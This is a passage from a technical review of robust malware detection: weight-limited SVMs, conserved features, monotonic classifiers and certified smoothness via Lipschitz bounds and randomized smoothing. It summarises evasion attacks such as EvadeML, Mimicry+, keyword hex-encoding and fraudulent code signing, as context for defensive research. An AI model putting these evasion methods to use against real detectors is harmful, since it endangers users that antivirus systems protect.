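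When the attacker knew the exact weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. Demontis, Melis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight was on average about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in a classifier that averaged 50 SVMs, and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

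On unmodified apps, Sec-SVM and the ordinary SVM performed only slightly worse than the averaged SVMs, which did best with a detection rate above 96%. The researchers also trained a version of Sec-SVM using only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because attackers cannot easily remove these features. This version detected significantly less unmodified malware.

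The limits also changed what the attacker did, because the tuning procedure chose a larger limit for positive weights, which mark an app as suspicious, than for negative ones. The simulated attacker therefore tended to remove suspicious features against Sec-SVM, while it mostly added harmless-looking ones against the other detectors. Removing a feature is usually harder than adding one, so the fifteen changes may also have been harder to make than the two.

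Some attacks defeat any choice of weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows only how common each feature is in benign and malicious apps and changes malware to match the benign ones. This attacker needs more changes than one who knows the weights, but after enough of them, the malware has almost the same features as benign apps, and no learning method can tell the two apart. The researchers attribute this to the choice of features, not to how the detector learns from them. They expected that an attacker would struggle to make so many changes without breaking the malware or leaving obvious traces, but their simulated attacks changed only the lists of features, so the experiment did not test this.

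### Selecting features with the attacker in mind

Engineers often keep only a small subset of features to save time and memory. An attacker may then need to change fewer features to evade the detector. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020; first published in a journal in 2016) presents a rule for choosing features that is similar to the one for Sec-SVM's limits. The rule is to maximize G + λS, where G is the accuracy without attack and S is the smallest number of changes that evades the detector, averaged over malicious inputs.

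One version of the method starts with no features and adds them one at a time, and another starts with all the features and drops them one at a time. At each step, the method trains and attacks a detector for every possible choice. This takes much longer than ordinary feature selection, but a defender can do it before deploying the detector.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on spam by selecting subsets from a list of 500 words and training a linear SVM on 2,500 emails. Without an attack, its results showed no statistically significant difference from those of ordinary feature selection. When the attacker changed up to 20 words per email, it always detected significantly more spam. But 20 changes still let the attacker evade the filter almost every time, even when the attacker knew the selected words but had to train a substitute filter on only 500 emails.

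A second test, on PDF malware, used an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and an attacker who could only add keywords. The method did better on average, but results varied a lot between runs, and few of the differences were significant against an attacker who knew the detector. It mainly selected keywords that appeared more often in malicious files. The attacker could not lower those counts to match legitimate files, so the gain seems to have come more from the choice of features than from spreading influence among them.

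### Does evenness predict robustness?

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how evenly a linear classifier's weights are spread and the average number of changes it takes to evade it. They trained 200 classifiers on 200 emails each and used the evenness measure associated with Kolcz and Teo. A strong correlation would have let defenders compare detectors without simulating attacks.

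Zhang and colleagues suggest that evenness fails because it depends only on the weights, not on the data. For example, suppose a spam filter is perfectly even, with every weight 1 in size. A spammer can evade it with one change if the message scores half a point above the threshold, but needs eleven changes if it scores ten and a half points above.

Limiting weights may still help despite this result. If the 200 classifiers differed only in their training emails, the evenness of their weights may have varied too little for an effect to appear. Sec-SVM's limits change the weights much more. Demontis, Russu and colleagues also found that the SVM that penalized its largest weight resisted sparse attacks best.

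Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, looked for a measure that takes the individual app into account. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the detector's decision on an app and then measured how evenly those contributions were spread. They compared three ways of calculating the contributions:

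- The plain gradient is just the list of weights in a linear detector, so the evenness is the same for every app.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so that only features present in the app count.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from an app with no features to the real app, then multiplies by the feature's value. For a linear detector, this gives the same result as gradient times input.

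Melis and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on the Drebin apps, from 2010 to 2012, and on the newer Tesseract apps, from 2014 to 2016. They simulated an attacker who could add features but not remove them, and gave each app a robustness score based on the detector's loss as the number of added features grew. The table gives the correlation between this score and the evenness of gradient times input for the four linear detectors, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

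| Detector | Drebin apps | Tesseract apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Evenness therefore helps predict which malicious apps are harder to disguise from a given detector, but less well for the newer apps. Evenness measured from the plain gradient was an unreliable predictor. For an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, its correlation with robustness was 0.04 on the Drebin apps and −0.78 on the Tesseract apps.

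The choice of evenness measure can also affect how much two detectors seem to differ in robustness. For one malicious app, the attacker had to add 31 features to evade the Gaussian-kernel SVM and 39 to evade Sec-SVM. The detectors' evenness scores on this app were 61% and 63% with the measure associated with Kolcz and Teo. They were 26% and 53% with the simpler measure, based on the largest contribution, which suggests a much bigger difference in robustness than there was in the attack.

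These results are compatible with the near-zero correlation that Zhang and colleagues found, because that study compared classifiers using only their weights, while the correlations in the table compare apps under the same detector and depend on which features each app contains. Melis and colleagues also found that detectors with more even contributions generally kept a higher detection rate under attack, but they compared only five kinds of detector. Sec-SVM, the most robust of the five, took more than 20 added features on average to evade, but it detected slightly less malware than the others without an attack.

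### What happened with real apps

These experiments all measured the attacker's effort by how much the features changed. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues altered real Android apps and checked that they still installed and started. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and attacked both Drebin's ordinary SVM and their own version of Sec-SVM. The attacker knew everything about each detector, including its weights.

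Before any attack, the ordinary SVM flagged 5,330 (90%) of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 (69%). This gap is much larger than the slight loss in the original experiment, but the weight limits are not the only cause. Pierazzi and colleagues trained Sec-SVM with different software, which found the best weights less reliably. The two detectors may also have had different false positive rates.

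The researchers attacked only malware that the detector had flagged. In the easier attack, the altered app only had to score just below the threshold, while in the harder one its score had to be well within the normal range for benign apps. The software that altered the apps sometimes failed, which the researchers attribute to bugs in a program analysis tool.

| Detector | Attacker's goal | Apps altered without a software error | Share of those that evaded detection |
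|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary SVM | Well within the benign range | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well within the benign range | 73.3% | 100% |

The attacks on Sec-SVM succeeded for at least 73% of the malware it had originally caught, even if we count every software error as a failed attack.

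Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones of 15 and 20, because the apps and counting methods were different. But the extra changes took the attacker little effort, since a single alteration to an app can change many features at once. By general measures such as size, the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded the ordinary SVM, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

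Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. The weight limits worked as the mathematics predicts, but changing extra features did not make the attack noticeably harder, contrary to the threat model's assumption. However, the test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues considered unlikely in practice. They had also suggested that a defender who can tell which features are harder to manipulate could set the limits to allow those features larger weights.

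## Does it help to rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change?

Detectors that account for what an attacker cannot easily change have withstood attacks that defeated ordinary detectors. One type, the monotonic classifier, withstands every attack that only adds content, however much the attacker adds. This protection usually lowers detection accuracy somewhat, and it lasts only while the defender is right about what attackers cannot change.

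### Influence and ease of change

A feature's influence depends on the detector, while how easily an attacker can change it depends on the file format and on what the attack has to do. The worst-case formula for a linear detector shows why a feature is dangerous only if it is both influential and easy to change. The dual norm in that formula omits the weight of any feature the attacker cannot change, so even a large weight adds nothing to the worst-case drop in score.

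Ordinary training cannot identify which features are hard to change, because it relies only on how features correlate with labels. Tong and colleagues point out that many features correlate with malicious PDFs only because attackers are lazy. One such feature is whether a file names an author, and an attacker can easily add a name. The features an attack needs, called conserved features, may also appear in harmless files, as does the part of a PDF that lists its pages. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear SVM to use only eight features, just three were conserved. The SVM had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

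### Finding conserved features in PDF malware

A PDF is a tree of objects, and the path to an object shows what it does. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues took malicious PDFs apart:

1. They deleted the objects of each file one at a time and ran the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer that watches for malicious behaviour. If the behaviour continued, the attack did not need that object.
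2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and ran the file again. An object counted as conserved only if both deleting and replacing it stopped the attack.
3. They merged the results into one list. They dropped a feature, along with any that depended on it, if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it.

They applied this to three detectors with yes-or-no features. SL2013 and Hidost are structure-based, meaning they check which paths a file contains. Eight of SL2013's 6,087 features and seven of Hidost's 961 were conserved. PDFRate is content-based and uses metadata and keyword counts. Four of its 135 features were conserved in a version that records only whether each value is zero.

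The list then enters adversarial training as a constraint. Starting from a malicious file with features x_M, the simulated attacker looks for features x that

minimize f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖₂²

subject to xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

Here f(x) is the detector's score and λ sets how strongly the attacker avoids large changes. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time until no change helps. Tong and colleagues added the resulting inputs to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process.

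EvadeML, the attack used to test the detectors, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs. It uses the detector's scores to guide its search and a sandbox to check that the malware still works. The table gives the share of 100 malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

| Detector | Original | Trained with no features fixed | Trained with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
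|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Fixing the conserved features helped the structure-based detectors most. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate already resisted EvadeML, but with these features fixed, training on simulated attacks reduced its accuracy on unmodified files by less. Without this constraint, some of the simulated attacks delete the malicious code itself.

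These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Like EvadeML, the procedure for finding conserved features uses deletion and replacement, and the same sandbox checked the results. The 100 test files were also ones whose malicious behaviour the sandbox could reliably recognize.

### Attacks the detectors had not trained against

Training on EvadeML gave good protection against EvadeML but often little against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never those trained with conserved features fixed. MalGAN changed only lists of features, but Tong and colleagues expected that an attacker could add the matching objects to a real PDF. Mimicry+, which makes a malicious PDF resemble the harmless files that the detector scores as least suspicious, largely evaded the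 EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate with numerical features. The versions trained on simulated feature changes remained robust.

A likely explanation is that EvadeML produces only the kinds of change its search finds, and Tong and colleagues trained on its attacks against just 40 files. The simulated attacker could change any feature outside the conserved list, so the detector trained against a wider range of attacks.

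Two further attacks got around the conserved features. One, Reverse Mimicry, inserts malicious JavaScript into a harmless PDF at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not check. A substantial share of its files evaded detectors that used only conserved features. The Hidost detector trained with the conserved features held fixed was almost 20 percentage points more robust.

The other attack writes keywords such as "JavaScript" as hexadecimal codes. PDF readers decode them, but the program that extracted PDFRate's features did not. A detector that used only the four conserved features missed every attack. The EvadeML-trained version with numerical features caught 30%, and the version with yes-or-no features, trained with conserved features fixed, caught 98%.

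Tong and colleagues were surprised that this training still worked after an attack had defeated the conserved features. In these tests, the list of conserved features was more useful as a constraint during training than as the only evidence for detection. Using only conserved features also lowered accuracy even when there was no attack. The eight-feature version of SL2013 missed 11% of unmodified malware and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files.

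### Monotonic classifiers

As with Android apps, adding content to malware is usually safer for the attacker than removing it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) use this in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* to build a detector whose score, f, never falls when a feature value rises. Formally, if no feature of x is larger than the same feature of x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

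Suppose the detector flags a file. An attacker who can only add content cannot lower any of the file's feature values, so the score cannot fall and the detector still flags the file. This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

A linear detector is monotonic if it has no negative weights. In the invented spam filter, only the word "minutes" has a negative weight. Setting that weight to zero raises the score of the spammer's altered message from 4.5 back to 6.0, over the threshold of 5. However, a genuine office newsletter about a prize draw might have the same five features. The filter must give both messages the same score, so it would now block the newsletter too.

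The argument also requires that adding content to the file never lowers a feature value. Incer and colleagues therefore redesigned many of the features in an existing detector for Windows programs. For example, they set one feature to 1 when a trusted company's digital signature is missing, because such a signature is hard to add. They replaced counts of file operations with features for "at least 2", "at least 4" and so on. They also dropped features that attackers can change freely, such as the network addresses a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

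Averaged over five test dates, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotonic one 61.9%, both with about 1% false positives. Incer and colleagues treat the difference of about 13 points as the loss in detection from making the detector secure, but it combines the effects of the monotonic constraint and of dropping half the features, which the experiment does not separate. They ran no attacks, so the claim of robustness rests on the argument above and on their judgement of each feature.

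A defender can recover much of the lost accuracy by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one does. In one test, this combination caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false positives. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and adding content could not hide those files. Microsoft has used monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that its other models missed.

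*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies monotonicity to logs of a running program's behavior, so that harmless-looking activity cannot lower the score. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) treats full monotonicity as a very strong requirement and proposes weaker ones. One requires a detector to withstand insertions only if they leave at least one main branch of the PDF's tree untouched.

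### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared ordinary and monotonic Android detectors on apps from 2021 to 2024. Their own detector, MalSets, uses a text encoder to turn each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small neural network then processes. For each position in the network's output, MalSets keeps only the largest value across the app's features, so adding a feature can raise these values but never lower them. A final linear layer with no negative weights computes the score.

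The five simulated attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The strongest, which knew the detector's weights, evaded both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM every time, but none of the five ever evaded a monotonic detector. Herzog and colleagues used precomputed effects of each piece of code on the features instead of rebuilding every app.

The table gives each detector's F1 score without an attack. F1 is high only if the detector catches most malware and most of what it flags is malicious.

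| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The scores are low partly because the test covered 30 months of new apps and each detector received labels for only 400 apps a month. The monotonic constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, but the constrained version still scored slightly higher than the ordinary versions of the other three detectors in the table.

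Part of the reason is that MalSets can use every feature in an app, while the others used a fixed list of 10,000. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give it at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware when using the fixed list, and for 3% when using all features.

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who removes or rewrites content. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove and disguise features, but did not test this. Their guarantee also does not protect against an attacker who corrupts the training data, for instance by adding malicious features to harmless apps.

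### Learning features that attacks cannot lower

Rewriting can defeat a monotonic detector because it lowers some features while raising others. For example, malware might replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx. The first count falls by one and the second rises by one, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector could safely use it.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* introduces ERDALT, a neural network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer is a linear transformation L with no added constant, and the remaining layers form a monotonic classifier. For each known attack with perturbation vector δ, training penalizes the network if any entry of L(δ) is negative.

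If no entry is negative for any possible change, the detector is robust to every sequence of those changes. Suppose an attacker makes changes with perturbation vectors δ₁, …, δₙ. Because L is linear,

L(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The changes therefore cannot lower any input to the monotonic classifier, and the score cannot fall.

This proof needs a finite set of perturbation vectors, all known during training. The paper motivates this by assuming that a change has the same effect on the features whatever file the attacker starts with. This is reasonable when the attacker swaps one function call for another, but less so when features measure proportions, because the effect then depends on what else is in the file. In practice, a defender has only a sample of attacks, so the paper calls ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

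The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. The proof gives no method for finding the transformation, and even the detector's own decision would qualify as a transformed feature.

The experiments used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features of Windows programs. Each protection method learned from 1,033 adversarial examples. The test then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had flagged, and counted a file as robust if all eight failed. The attacks had access to a detector's output but not its weights. In the table, AUC is the probability that, without any attack, a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

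| Detector | AUC | Robust files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest without features that known attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

Monotonic layers alone made the network less robust. Many EMBER features are proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs, and adding content to a file can lower them. Combining the monotonic layers with the linear layer raised robustness to 96% and gave a slightly higher AUC than the ordinary network had. Adding adversarial training stopped every attack but cut AUC by 7.5 points.

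A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. It dropped every feature that any of the example attacks had lowered and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the rest. This lowered AUC by one point and stopped all the attacks. Random forests were already more accurate than neural networks on this task, so the comparison does not isolate the value of ERDALT's transformation.

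### When the defender misjudges the attacker

All these methods depend on a judgement about what attackers can change. So do Chen and colleagues' low-cost features and the version of Erdemir and colleagues' training that leaves some features unchanged. Even a partly correct judgement can have unpredictable effects. Tong and colleagues repeated their training with only the JavaScript-related features fixed, a choice a human expert might make. SL2013 then resisted EvadeML on every file, compared with 87% when they used the full list. Hidost resisted on only 53%, compared with 70% when no features were fixed.

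How hard a feature is to change also depends on who the attacker is. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* lists 40 features, chosen by hand, that are hard to change without the malware's source code. A random forest using them reached an AUC of 94.6% and resisted attacks on 98.5% of files. Criminals who rent malware may not have its source code, but the malware's author does, and can remove an imported function that a renter would have to leave in place.

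A feature can also become easier to change over time. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted company's signature. Microsoft later reported that several malware families carried trusted certificates, often because attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. By 2026, criminals could buy malware signing as a service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that created more than a thousand fraudulent certificates to sign other criminals' malware, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it charged between $5,000 and $9,000. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the group kept adapting as Microsoft closed its accounts and revoked its certificates.

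Incer and colleagues' detector might still withstand this method. It counts a signature as evidence of harmlessness only if it comes from a well-known signer that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, so a certificate in the name of an unknown company would not help an attacker. A detector that accepted any valid certificate as evidence of harmlessness would be much easier to fool. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid the problem because they don't use certificates.

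## How is a classifier made smooth, and what does smoothness guarantee?

Global smoothness, unlike methods that rely on hard-to-change features, does not require knowing what attackers can change. If a detector's score changes slowly enough everywhere, no small change to an input can alter the decision, whichever features it affects. Some methods of making a classifier smooth come with a proof of this, while others only make it more likely. Most of this research measures a change by its Euclidean length.

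### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose a detector flags an input x when its score g(x) is above zero, and the score has Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation δ can then move the score by at most L‖δ‖. Changing the decision requires moving the score by at least |g(x)|, so no perturbation smaller than |g(x)|/L can do it. This bound is the input's certified radius. For example, an input with a score of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.3 when L is 2.

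The invented spam filter scores the original message one point over the threshold, and its Lipschitz constant is 2.5 when the size of a perturbation is the sum of its changes. The certified radius is therefore 1/2.5 = 0.4. Adding or removing a single word is a change of size 1, so the certificate does not cover even the smallest attack.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is at least m/L. It equals m/L for a linear detector but can be larger for a nonlinear one, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere and the score may change much more gently near the input.

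A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, according to *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might reduce it further.

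### Several classes

An image classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Its margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the decision cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

M / (√2 · L)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 comes from the worst case, in which a perturbation lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount t. The list of scores then moves a Euclidean distance of √2·t, but the margin shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2 and L is 1, the certified radius is about 0.57.

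Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

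### Does the bound have to hold everywhere?

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived a certificate that needs only a local bound in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Let M be the margin at the input, and let G be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a chosen distance R of the input. The decision cannot change within the smaller of R and M/G. A larger R allows a larger certificate, but it may also include steeper regions, which raise G, so the defender tries several values of R and keeps the largest certificate.

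They argue that a global bound is poorly suited to classifiers. An ideal classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes steeply between classes, so its global constant depends only on the steep parts. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, local bounds gave certificates up to about eight times larger on average than global bounds did.

However, most of this gap may come from how researchers calculate the global bound. For a small, ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a bound about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. That estimate was only 1.13 times their estimate of the local constant. Both estimates come from searching for steep gradients, so the true constants could be higher.

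A global bound may also not have to weaken certificates at all. The distance from an input to the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, never changes by more than the input moves. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier using this distance as its score would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exact certificates. However, it is hard to train a network to compute such a score.

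The main ways of making a classifier smooth differ in how much they prove:

| Method | What limits the slope | Is the limit proved? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | An extra term in the training loss | No, only encouraged | Near the training data |
| Layers with bounded constants | The design of each layer | Yes | Everywhere |
| Adversarial training | Training on altered inputs | No, only encouraged | Near the training data |
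| Randomized smoothing | Averaging over random noise | Yes, but each certificate relies on sampling and can be wrong with a small, stated probability | Everywhere |

### Penalizing gradients

The most direct method is to add the size of the gradients to the training loss. Hein and Andriushchenko use a penalty they call the Cross-Lipschitz regularizer. For n training inputs and K classes with scores f₁, …, f_K, it is

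(1/nK²) × the sum of ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖₂² over all training inputs i and all pairs of classes l and m

The penalty applies to differences between gradients because only differences between scores affect the decision. Adding the same function to every class's score leaves the decision, the training loss and this penalty unchanged. On handwritten digits, a Gaussian-kernel classifier trained with this penalty made fewer errors and was harder to fool than one trained with the standard penalty.

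The penalty measures the slope only at the training inputs. A score can be flat there and steep a short distance away, just as the logistic function is flat in its tails and steep near its midpoint. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore calculate their certificates separately, after training, from an upper bound on the gradients around each test input. Those certificates are proved, but the computation they require grows quickly with the number of layers.

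A related method samples points around the training data instead of calculating gradients. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, start with a classifier that compares each input with stored examples, called prototypes, and picks the class of the nearest. Such a classifier has a simple certificate, but for images it works well only on the output of a neural network, and an unconstrained network can turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output. If the network is L-Lipschitz around an input, a certified radius of ε for its output gives a certified radius of ε/L for the image.

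Khan and colleagues encourage this property by adding random noise to training images and penalizing the network whenever its output changes by more than L times as much as the image. On handwritten digits, their classifier kept about 53% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.20, while all the classifiers with unconstrained networks failed almost completely. But random samples can miss the direction in which the output changes fastest, so they call this robustness empirical rather than certified.

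### Building networks from layers with known constants

A neural network applies one layer after another, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If one layer can stretch a difference between inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. For a linear layer and Euclidean distance, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Most of the nonlinear functions between layers have a constant of 1 or less. Luo and colleagues correct earlier papers that gave the constant as 1 for both the sigmoid function and softmax; it is 1/4 for sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Certificates computed with the old values are valid but smaller than necessary.

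The product of the layers' constants bounds the network's slope at every input. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually too loose to be useful, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared the product with an estimate of the steepest slope near the data. For ResNet-110, a standard image network, the estimate was 235 and the product was about 23 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the estimate was 22 and the product was 37.

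Designers keep the product small by using layers that preserve length, as a rotation does. The weight matrix W of such a layer is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix I. All its singular values are 1, so any number of these layers still has a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- Training can include a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I. This brings W close to an orthogonal matrix but not exactly to one, so the constant may be slightly above 1.
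- The network can calculate W from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions, this is a rotation, and training is free to choose the angle.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

The last two give an exact constant of 1, provided the computer's arithmetic is accurate enough. Defenders who measure the constant instead can underestimate it. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping too early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

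Even when the constant L is known, certificates can be small because the margin may be tiny. Tsuzuku and colleagues train the network to have a larger margin. If the defender wants a radius of c, training adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before calculating the loss, so the correct class has to win by that much for the network to count as right. If c is extremely large, the best the network can do is give the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly smooth but useless as a classifier.

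Fixing L at 1 is common but can leave a network too inflexible to produce large margins. Chiron and colleagues instead adjust L after each pass through the training data. They lower it if the network's confidence exceeds its accuracy on held-out examples and raise it if confidence falls below accuracy. In one set of experiments, confidence and accuracy matched best when L was about 32. The certificate stays as strong at a larger L if the margins grow in proportion.

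### Adversarial training as a way to flatten the loss

Adversarial training does not limit the slope directly. Instead, it chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

minimize the average over training examples of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one example, and the outer minimum is the usual search for good parameters. In practice, training alternates between the two. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method for the inner problem:

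1. Start at the training input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Take a small step in a direction that increases the loss.
3. If the perturbation is now over the budget, move it back to the nearest point that is not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the parameters to lower the loss at the final point.

When the perturbation budget ε is small, the worst loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇loss‖*, where the gradient is taken with respect to the input. Training to lower the worst loss therefore flattens the loss around each training example, much as a gradient penalty does. But PGD also evaluates the loss at points away from the example, so training with it can reduce steep slopes that a penalty computed only at the example would miss.

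PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues explain that training then minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss, and the true worst loss could be much higher. The most robust adversarially trained model they cite for CIFAR-10 was trained on 300 million generated images and kept 74% accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

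Randomized smoothing can make any classifier smooth without changing its design. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every input value. The guarantee applies to the most common answer and not to the original classifier, which may be as sensitive to small input changes as before.

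Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier returns class A for x plus noise. To see how fast p can change, write the noise as σZ, where Z is a list of independent standard normal values.

1. Suppose x moves a small distance in some direction u of length 1. Moving the input has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise. From the formula for the Gaussian density, p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of Z·u, counting draws where the classifier returns A at their value of Z·u and all others as zero.
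2. The quantity Z·u is itself a standard normal variable. The classifier returns A on a share p of the draws, so the average is largest if these are the draws with the highest Z·u. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left.
3. The rate of change of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

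The same argument applied to the lowest draws limits how fast p can fall. Therefore, the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz at every input, however irregular the original classifier is.

The certificate follows as before. Let p_A be the probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls at a rate of at most 1/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. The certified radius is

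(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two transformed values are about 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the remaining 10% of the votes were split among several classes and p_B were only 0.05, the radius would be about 0.73.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. The formula then uses a lower confidence limit for p_A and an upper one for p_B to keep the certificate valid. Suppose the network assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to class A and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of error. The lower limit for p_A is then about 0.89, and using 1 minus this limit for p_B gives a radius of about 0.61 instead of 0.64.

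Estimating p_B separately can give a larger radius, but the risk of error must then be divided among the estimates for all the classes. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so each share is tiny and the confidence limits become wide. Delattre and colleagues therefore merge the less likely classes, which usually leaves three to five groups to estimate.

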